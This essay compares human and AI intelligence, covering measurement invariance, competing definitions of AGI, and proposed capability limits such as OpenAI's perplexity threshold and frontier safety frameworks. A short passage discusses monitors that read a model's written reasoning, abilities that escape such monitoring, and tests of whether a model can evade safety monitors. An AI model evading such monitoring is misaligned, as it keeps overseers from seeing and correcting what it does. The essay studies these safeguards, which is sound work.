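A decisive experiment would need new questions that no AI system could have seen in training. For example, researchers could write 30 questions for each of four abilities, such as algebra, factual knowledge, planning, and keeping track of objects. People and AI systems would have to get the questions in the same format, with the same tools and instructions to do their best. The instructions could not ask the AI systems to imitate students, because the experiment is meant to measure the systems' own abilities.

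People can't be expected to answer 120 questions in one sitting, so each person could take 60, with enough shared questions to link the sets. The researchers should recruit at least 800 people, including both specialists and the general public, so that about 400 answer each question. The AI systems should include old and small models as well as the latest, so that the people and the AI systems overlap in ability.

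The number of AI systems would be the main limitation. If about half of a group answers a question correctly, the standard error of its difficulty is roughly 2 ÷ √N logits, where N is the number of independent test-takers. With 400 people, that is 0.1. With 100 AI systems, it is 0.2, which gives a standard error of about 0.22 for the gap in difficulty between the groups. The experiment could barely detect a question whose gap differed by half a logit from the gap on the other questions. With 25 AI systems, the standard error of the gap would be 0.41, and a difference of half a logit could easily be due to chance.

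Researchers would need models with different training data and designs, from as many developers as possible, because repeated runs of one model would not count as independent systems. They should treat closely related models as a cluster. If they could not find 100 independent models, they could still look for gaps of one or two logits, which the fraction study suggests may be common.

The analysis would follow the usual order of invariance tests. The researchers should decide beforehand how much variation they would accept, to prevent arguments afterwards. For example, they might require 80% of the questions testing an ability to be within half a logit of a common gap.

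The invented figures below show three possible results if the loadings were equal. Each number is how many logits easier a question is for the average AI than for the average person.

| Result | Three algebra questions | Three planning questions |
|---|---|---|
| One gap for everything | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 |
| One gap for each ability | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | −1.0, −0.9, −1.1 |
| No common gap | 5.0, 0.2, −2.1 | 3.1, −4.0, 0.8 |

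The first result would support a single scale for people and AI. The second would support a separate scale for each ability, with units set by people's results. Any overall ranking would still depend on how we weighted algebra against planning. The third would support Sühr and colleagues, since even questions about the same subject would not measure the same thing in both groups. We could then compare people and AI only on particular sets of tasks, as the accounting firm does with its tax returns.

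A gap common to the whole test could still come from an advantage that disappears outside it, so researchers should also check whether people and AI systems with the same estimated ability do equally well on real jobs.

Researchers could do a smaller version with only one AI system, running it 100 times on each of the new questions and comparing its success rates with those of 400 people. This could show whether any level of human ability would produce the system's pattern of answers, though not whether the loadings were equal. If no level did, there would be no reason to place the system on the human scale, whatever its total score.

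The uneven abilities of current AI systems make the first of the three results unlikely. Choosing between the other two is harder, because the best evidence of uneven gaps within a single subject comes from models that were imitating schoolchildren.

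## What definitions of AGI compare

Anyone who defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence has to choose what to compare, and the earliest definitions already differed. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Mark Gubrud introduced the term AGI in 1997 for systems that could take over almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as the title for a book. The book's definition required a system to have some understanding and control of itself, solve complex problems in many contexts and learn to solve new ones, but it did not mention people. Most later definitions compare AI with people, but they differ in what they compare.

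### Surpassing people in every domain

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. According to *A Definition of AGI*, Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Good's machine must be ahead in every intellectual activity, so we can apply his definition without weighing algebra against planning. "Far" and "greatly" require some measure of the gap within each domain, but a rough one would be enough, such as how often the machine beats the best person.

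However, an AI with uneven abilities may never qualify. It could prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove and still fall short of Good's standard because some people were better at keeping track of objects. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few gaps, but the number of gaps depends on how finely we divide the domains. An AI could also be dangerous long before it met either definition. *A Definition of AGI* lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen.

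### Doing people's work

OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares output, so an employer could check it job by job, as the accounting firm did with its tax returns.

If AGI is defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, tasks are weighted by their prices, which AI can change. Suppose AI outperforms people at tasks that make up 60% of the value of all work. If competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90% and other prices stay the same, they make up only 13% of the total (6 out of 46). The AI is as capable as before, but it no longer meets the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that forecasters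 often use a threshold that avoids this problem by fixing the year, which is whether AI could do more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025.

Small differences in wording can also matter a great deal. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which AI experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those forecasts are now old, but the 69-year gap is striking because machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

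The charter's definition is reasonable for predicting what will happen to work but is a poor guide to cognition. A machine may replace a worker because it is cheap, and people have many abilities that nobody pays for. *A Definition of AGI* makes a similar objection to defining AGI by profit, since the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered such a definition, with a threshold of $100 billion.

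### Ranking AI among people

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares AI with skilled adults. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as AGI at one of these levels, a system must reach that level on a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues placed the language models of the time at "Emerging", one level below Competent.

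Percentiles require only a ranking, so they avoid the problem of unequal steps on a scale. But they depend on the reference group. For example, an AI that plays chess as well as the median club player is better than the great majority of adults. Like levels based on the world's population, percentiles can't distinguish between two systems that both outperform everyone in the group.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a more detailed version. It gives an AI a percentile for each of ten faculties, such as perception, learning and social cognition, and reports them as a profile without a total. It suggests that an AI above the median on all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately. But if the faculties correlated at 0.5, about the average for human mental tests, an AI exactly at the median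 on every faculty would be better than only about 9% of people on all ten. An AI at the 99th percentile on every faculty would be better than at least 90% of people on all ten, whatever the correlations.

### Learning new tasks

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns tasks it was not prepared for, so knowing a great deal does not count for much. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory.

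AI has improved quickly on them. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 85%, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. But the same model scored only 0.43% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Developers have since released stronger models, so neither figure describes the best AI now. The gap between the two scores shows how much a measure of learning depends on which new tasks the designers choose.

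### The AGI Score

Krakauer observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence mostly without drawing on research on human testing. An important exception is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in 2025. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They divide cognition into ten abilities taken from the CHC model, each worth up to 10% of the total score.

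Each ability has several parts. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. In one sample question, the AI has to name a person it met yesterday. The set of questions isn't fixed, and anyone can grade an AI using the best tests available. The table shows the results as percentages of full marks.

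| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average (AGI Score)** | **27** | **57** |

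GPT-5's 57% is the arithmetic mean of ten scores, so full marks in mathematics make up for a zero in long-term memory storage. High scores can't make up for a zero in a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so GPT-5's geometric mean is zero.

The geometric mean also has a weakness, because small differences between scores near zero can change it greatly. If GPT-5 scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 39, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 57.1. *A Definition of AGI* lists the storage score as 0% in its tables but describes it elsewhere as "near 0%", and the geometric mean depends heavily on which is used.

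Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, which fits a geometric mean better than the arithmetic mean they use. They also warn that the total could mislead, because an AI could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the score for each ability. The total also depends on the weights chosen. If each ability could count for anything from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's score could range from 44% to 71%.

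### Why the score stops at human level

The AGI Score gives at most 10 points for each ability. GPT-5, which scores 57% overall, already has full marks in mathematics, so an otherwise identical model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same score. The AGI Score can therefore show that an AI matches a well-educated adult, but not how far it exceeds one.

Because of the cap, an AI can reach 100% only by getting full marks for every ability. Without it, an AI with GPT-5's other scores could average 100% by scoring 530% in mathematics, despite having no memory storage. When every score is 100%, the arithmetic and geometric means agree and the weights make no difference, so the definition of AGI is much less arbitrary than the percentage of progress towards it.

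A well-educated adult might not get 100%. The score has 47 separately graded parts. If 90% of well-educated adults could pass each part, and passing one were unrelated to passing another, fewer than one in 100 would pass them all. Abilities are correlated, so the share would be higher, but full marks would probably still be unusual. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticises existing efforts to measure AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

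We know of no published AGI Score for a model released in 2026. Even *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) uses scores from the original paper. The 57% is therefore one model's score from 2025, and today's best models could score much higher.

### Whether human ability categories carry over to AI

Psychologists identified the CHC abilities by finding which test scores rise and fall together among people. Scores might group differently among AIs. For example, Ilić and Gignac had to combine knowledge and reading into one factor for language models. If we did the same with the AGI Score and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would get 53% instead of 57%.

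Hendrycks and his co-authors could defend their categories by treating the score as a checklist. A driving test can have separate sections for parking and road signs whether or not these are distinct traits. Likewise, the CHC model can ensure that a test of AI covers a wide range of tasks, even if AI abilities have a different structure. They do describe their definition as a collection of well-scoped tasks, and one co-author, Olawale Salaudeen, has suggested that AI may not share human traits.

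Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, supports part of this defence. Reynolds argues that the CHC model can organise the content of a test even without evidence that AI systems share the human pattern of correlations. But each further use of the scores, whether to measure a capability, predict performance on other tasks or make a decision, requires additional evidence. Scoring every ability from 0 to 100 also doesn't make a point in one ability equal to a point in another.

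The checklist defence conflicts with how *A Definition of AGI* treats workarounds. An AI may name the person it met yesterday because its developer has put the whole conversation back into its context window, the text it can read at one time. This would pass a checklist, but Hendrycks and his co-authors call it a "capability contortion" that hides a lack of long-term memory. They also say they want to find out whether AI has the underlying abilities that people have, which is a claim about traits.

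They could reply that the workaround fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context, so a longer checklist would expose it without referring to traits. That reply works for the tasks evaluators test, but it gives them no reason to expect that an AI that passes all of those will also pass the ones they left out. We expect this of a person with a good memory because we know how performance on different memory tasks correlates in people. To expect the same of AI, we need evidence that performance on those tasks correlates in AI too.

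### Penalising uneven abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strong abilities hide missing ones. The alternative uses a family of averages:

average = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the formula's results over all values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, based on an earlier AGI Score of 58% for GPT-5.

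This avoids choosing a single average, but the range of p is still a choice, and one zero has a large effect. Suppose an AI scored 100% on nine abilities and 0% on memory storage. Its AGI Score would be 90% and its geometric mean would be 0. Its coherence score would be about 36%, because every average with p at or below 0 would be zero.

Fourati replaces each zero score with one millionth of full marks to keep the calculation from breaking down. The reported geometric mean for GPT-5 is therefore 16%, although the exact value is 0. A replacement a thousand times smaller would give 8%, so the figure reflects this computational convenience more than anything about GPT-5.

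The penalty also depends on where we apply it. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning is an average that includes a zero for working out unstated rules from feedback. If we also used exact geometric means within each ability, GPT-5 would score zero on seven of the ten.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results than 58% is. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on that test. But these percentages have no common unit, so the similarity may be a coincidence. It also may not have lasted. If GPT-5.5 still had no long-term memory storage, its coherence score could not have been above 40%, less than half its ARC-AGI-2 result. The measure is a reasonable warning that abilities are missing, but the profile also shows which ones.

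### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, February 2026) that current AI systems are generally intelligent. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They argue that there is no exact threshold, but that we recognise clear cases. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

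They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in a University of California article. The lowest tier is basic literacy and conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In their view, the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and few people reach the third. Since then, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* has reported dozens of open problems solved by AI or with heavy AI assistance. This is some evidence that AI has reached the third tier, at least in mathematics.

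Chen and colleagues argue about whether AI counts as generally intelligent, which does not establish that it exceeds people. We can know that two people are both tall without knowing which is taller. Their argument also depends on dropping requirements that other definitions keep. They argue that intelligence does not require autonomy, since an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent, but OpenAI's charter requires autonomy. Chen and colleagues also dismiss the objection that AI needs far more data than a child, because a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. Chollet's definition, however, is about how efficiently a system learns. The same AI system could therefore be an AGI under Chen and colleagues' definition but not under OpenAI's or Chollet's, even if everyone agreed on what it could do.

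In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, but treat it as human bias when critics ask for control of a body. Leaving out physical tasks makes it easier for a language model to do "almost all" of the rest. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as if they meant the same thing.

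Tim Maudlin's objection comes closest to the problem of invariance. Chen and colleagues point out that we judge other people's intelligence from their behaviour and think we should judge AI the same way. Maudlin replies that we also know other people have human brains, which is relevant evidence. A large enough table of stored answers could in principle imitate any conversation without being intelligent. So the same behaviour can support different conclusions about a person and a machine, much as the same test score can reflect different trait levels in two groups.

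Maudlin is right that behaviour alone does not show how a system produces its answers. His objection counts against the claim that AI has the same trait as people, but it does not count against comparisons of performance. Someone who needs a contract translated, for example, may care only about the translation.

### A framework for judging claims about AGI

Aguilera Briones takes a step back from the dispute and assesses the definitions themselves. The framework rates each one as low, partial or high on five questions:

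- Could competent evaluators agree on whether a system passes?
- Does passing require a broad range of abilities?
- Is it clear whether the system must be autonomous?
- Is the comparison group specific enough?
- Will the test mean the same thing over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular result, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check this, and who can change the rules. The ratings are not added up, because a total would hide the disagreements that the framework is meant to show.

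Aguilera Briones examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim could hold only if AGI is defined by performance at selected tasks. The AGI Score also uses well-educated adults as its comparison group, but it requires a full set of abilities, which the models of 2025 did not have. Someone can therefore use the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests a demanding standard, while applying a much easier test.

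That diagnosis is useful, but the ratings are one person's judgement, and nobody else has yet checked whether they would give the same ones. For instance, the AGI Score is rated "high" for specifying its comparison group, even though most members of that group may be unable to get full marks. The verdicts on AI systems also rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025, including the 24% result on ARC-AGI-2.

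### Shifting goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever AI meets it. Scientific American gives chess as an example. Many people treated chess as a test of thinking, but it mattered much less as one after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025 and got little attention for it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine real intelligence in this way to keep it distinctively human.

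Sometimes there is a good reason to drop a test, as there was with chess. Chess seemed a sensible test because people who play it well can usually do many other things. Deep Blue played well but could do almost nothing else, so chess turned out to be a poor indicator of general ability in machines.

A critic who makes this argument should be able to name an ability that the old test was supposed to indicate and that the AI still lacks. If the AI then acquires it, the critic should accept that the objection has been met. Testers should also give any new test to people. If most people fail it, it may be a good test for superintelligence, but it can't be the minimum for human-level intelligence. A test that requires both PhD-level mathematics and prizewinning fiction is too hard to be that minimum, because most people would fail it.

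Making a definition easier to meet can also be an unfair change. Someone who promised a machine that could do most human work, then announced AGI when a chatbot passed a set of exams, would have changed the definition as much as any sceptic. Aguilera Briones recommends that changes be recorded and apply only to future results, so that older scores keep their meaning. The ARC-AGI puzzles meet much of this standard because each version is numbered separately, so GPT-5.5's failure on the third does not erase its success on the second.

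### Which definitions survive a failure of invariance

If researchers showed that human tests do not measure the same traits in AI as in humans, definitions of AGI that compare performance on tasks would still be usable, but definitions that depend on inferring a shared trait would not.

| Definition | What it compares | If invariance fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good's and Bostrom's superintelligence | Performance in each domain | Still usable |
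| OpenAI's charter | Output at work | Still usable |
| Levels of AGI | Percentiles on tasks | Still usable for the tasks tested |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Percentiles on faculties | Usable only as percentiles on the tests |
| Chollet's definition | Efficiency at learning new tasks | Still usable for the tasks tested |
| AGI Score of 100% | Mastery of a list of tasks | Usable as a checklist |
| AGI Score below 100%, or a coherence score | An average of abilities | A summary of results, not an amount of intelligence |
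| Chen and colleagues' argument | Evidence for general intelligence | Weaker, because it infers a trait from behaviour |

Good's definition is hard to apply because nobody can test every intellectual activity. Anyone who declares that an AI meets it must generalise from the activities they did test. OpenAI's definition is easier to check because we can list jobs and sample the work. *Beyond the Turing test*, from CHIA, a Cambridge University centre for AI research, describes a proposal to judge whether an AI's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, which avoids the general question.

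None of these definitions provides a general measure of how far an AI is above people. Percentiles stop rising once an AI beats everyone, and the AGI Score stops at 100%. The charter requires AI to outperform people at most work but doesn't specify by how much.

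## Limits and thresholds in AI safety frameworks

The limits OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 would require a measure of how far AI is ahead of people. The company called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. OpenAI did not say who would check that laboratories complied or what would happen to one that didn't. It also left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, thought OpenAI's essay in effect set no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that depends on a safeguard holds until the safeguard exists.

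The phrase "relative to people" could still weaken the limits. If human abilities include whatever people can do with AI tools, a better AI raises both the human level and the limit. In another 2026 publication, quoted by europe.pub, OpenAI described AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". If those people have the same AI, they can hand in its answers, so it can outperform them only if they make those answers worse. If they have an older AI, the comparison depends on which one.

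### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. To measure perplexity, they give the model new text and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

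loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main results. The perplexities in the table follow from the formula, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

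| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, which it expects |

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that Pachocki associates the first level with fluent conversation. Between GPT-3.5 and the mathematical model, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 37% to 47%. Nobody could have predicted new mathematics from those two percentages alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

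The table contains no human comparison, and adding one would not help much. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020. A limit at the human level of perplexity would therefore have ruled out models that could barely hold a conversation. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), two months before the perplexity proposal, Pachocki wrote that the intelligence of these systems is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". A limit on perplexity would instead restrict how far new AI models can go beyond older ones.

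A limit on loss might restrain abilities that monitoring misses, which is a better argument for the measure than its resemblance to IQ. One of OpenAI's main ways of monitoring a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that better pretraining also makes models much smarter when they write out no reasoning, so monitors who rely on that text see less of what a model can do. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would not cross the first limit until their monitoring reached a concrete milestone.

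Such a limit could start to matter soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one. The mathematician and philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is short.

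### Equal losses, unequal models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful outputs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

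| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a limit on loss, because it has the lowest loss of the four models but is less capable than o1 and o3 by this index. A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A safety limit needs an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), concludes that loss tends to give only a lower bound.

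Comparability fails here even among AI systems, with no people involved. If loss measured capability in the same way for every model, equally capable models would have the same expected loss however they were trained. GPT-4.5 falls between GPT-4o and o1 in capability, so its loss should also be about 0.904. The reasoning models o1 and o3 gained abilities that their loss does not reflect, much as scores in the vocabulary example did not reflect learners' verbal ability.

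Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and its index also has limits. Benchmarks contain many problems in mathematics, science and coding, which developers also use for reinforcement learning, so the index may overstate how much the reasoning models improved at other things. But even if the gap were much smaller, loss would still be a poor guide to which model is more dangerous.

### Comparing one laboratory with another

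Each laboratory measures loss on its own code. A loss of 0.76 at OpenAI and 0.60 at another company would not show which had the better model, because the second company's code might be more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. In measurement invariance terms, the two tests have no anchor items, meaning shared items that would link their scores. According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even slopes must be compared with care, because a repetitive codebase leaves less room for improvement.

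How a model divides text into tokens also affects the result. Suppose the values of −ln p for a 1,000-character passage add up to 250 for each of two models. The first model divides the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss per token is 1.00. The second uses longer tokens and needs only 200, so its loss per token is 1.25, although it predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives both models 0.25. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

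A developer could also raise a model's loss on purpose. Ivanov's extreme example, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, is a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice this, but small changes to the training data or the test format would be harder to spot.

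Independent evaluators could solve some of these problems by testing every laboratory's models on the same secret text and measuring loss per character instead of per token. The losses would then be comparable as measures of prediction, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 would remain.

### How much a limit on perplexity would slow AI

The size of that gap matters for policy, because a limit on loss slows progress only to the extent that progress comes from pretraining. Ivanov estimated this for 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's ECI score from its loss before reinforcement learning and its release date:

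ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

Among models with the same loss, scores rose by an estimated c = 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the limit had no other effects, scores would rise by about 14 points in two years under it, instead of 27.

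The estimate barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code. This partly answers another criticism from Ord, who pointed out that recent models train on more code and might therefore look better on OpenAI's test than they are.

However, these developers could improve their models in any way they liked. Under a limit, they would have more reason to invest in the methods it leaves open. Kaplan expects laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that they could also use the time to find better training methods. The share of progress that continued could then be well above 52%. Ivanov also warns that results from open models may not apply to the leading closed ones.

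Kaplan supports sharing loss data but wants to combine several measures. Faisal lists three: a capability index calculated after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors would work inside each laboratory to verify the results. None of these measures requires comparing artificial intelligence with human intelligence.

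### What existing frameworks compare

Companies' published safety frameworks also don't use a general comparison with human intelligence. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards, then test whether a model has any of them. The table summarises some thresholds from the 2025 versions of three frameworks. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

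| Framework | A specific dangerous capability | A human role | The speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | Dramatically accelerating the growth of AI capabilities |
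| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Giving novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Having the same effect as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Completing a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Helping people with low to moderate resources to cause severe harm with such weapons | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Substantially accelerating AI progress beyond historical rates |

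The thresholds in the first column describe what people could do with the AI. Those in the second compare AI with people, but only at a particular job in a particular organisation. OpenAI also measures the effect on its researchers against how they worked in 2024, so the human baseline does not rise as their AI tools improve. Its later proposal for limits relative to people does not fix the baseline in this way.

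The word "fully" in some of these thresholds matters when an AI's profile is jagged. Suppose AI does 90% of a researcher's work almost instantly, and the other 10% takes as long as before. The researcher can now finish ten times as many projects, although the AI has not fully automated the job. If developers waited for full automation, they might miss most of the acceleration that worries them. The thresholds in the last column avoid this problem because they measure the acceleration, whichever skills cause it.

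None of the three frameworks set a ceiling on a general index. The closest thing was a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which required a full assessment of a new model for dangerous capabilities after a fourfold increase in "effective compute". Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in training methods. Crossing the threshold did not by itself mean that the model was dangerous.

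### A composite under its limit

A ceiling on a composite score would be a poor substitute for separate thresholds. Suppose, for example, that regulators test AI models on five skills. On each skill, 0 is the average expert in that field, and 1 is one standard deviation above that average. Regulators require that a model's average score across the five skills not exceed 1.

| Skill | Model A | Model B |
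|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in secure software | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| General programming | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Planning | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Keeping track of objects | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| **Average** | **0.9** | **1.1** |

Model A is within the limit, even though its ability to find software flaws is six standard deviations above the average expert's. If experts' abilities follow a normal distribution, only about one expert in a billion would be that good. Model B exceeds the limit despite being slightly worse than the average expert at the one skill an attacker would want. Lowering the limit would not help, because any limit that stopped model A would also stop model B.

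The more skills the composite includes, the less it limits any one of them. If there are n skills, the limit is L, and the average score on the other skills is m, the dangerous skill can reach

nL − (n − 1)m

If the average score across all skills is limited to 1 and the other skills average 0.5, a single skill can score as high as 3 when there are five skills, 5.5 when there are ten, and 10.5 when there are twenty. Including more skills makes an index better for describing general ability but worse for controlling a particular danger.

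Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly among real AI models, which narrows the gap seen in model A but can still leave a large one. If a dangerous skill has a correlation of r with the index, its standard deviation among models with the same index score is √(1 − r²) times its standard deviation among all models. For a correlation of 0.9, that is 44%. If skill scores had a standard deviation of 20 points among all models, about one model in 40 would be at least 17 points better at the dangerous skill than its index score predicted. Those 17 points are more than a year of progress on a scale where the best models gain 14 points a year.

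The correlation could also fall after a limit took effect. A company that had reached the limit might train its next model to be better at profitable skills and let unprofitable ones get worse. Finding software flaws could easily be one of the skills that improve, because it is valuable to companies that defend computer systems.

### A link to harm or a shared trait

A safety threshold has to be a reliable sign of harm, but it doesn't have to measure the same trait in AI and people. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, with or without an AI model. Suppose four of 50 people succeed without the model and 20 of another 50 succeed with it. Access to the model has raised the success rate from 8% to 40%, an increase of 32 percentage points with a margin of error of about 16. The test compares two groups of people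 doing the same task, so it doesn't require placing the AI on a human scale. It shows that the model helps, whether the model understands biology or has memorised a good manual.

The claim that the model understands biology better than a biologist is different, because it depends on measurement invariance: the test must measure the same thing in people and AI. If it doesn't, the results don't support that claim, but the 32-point increase in successful attacks is just as serious.

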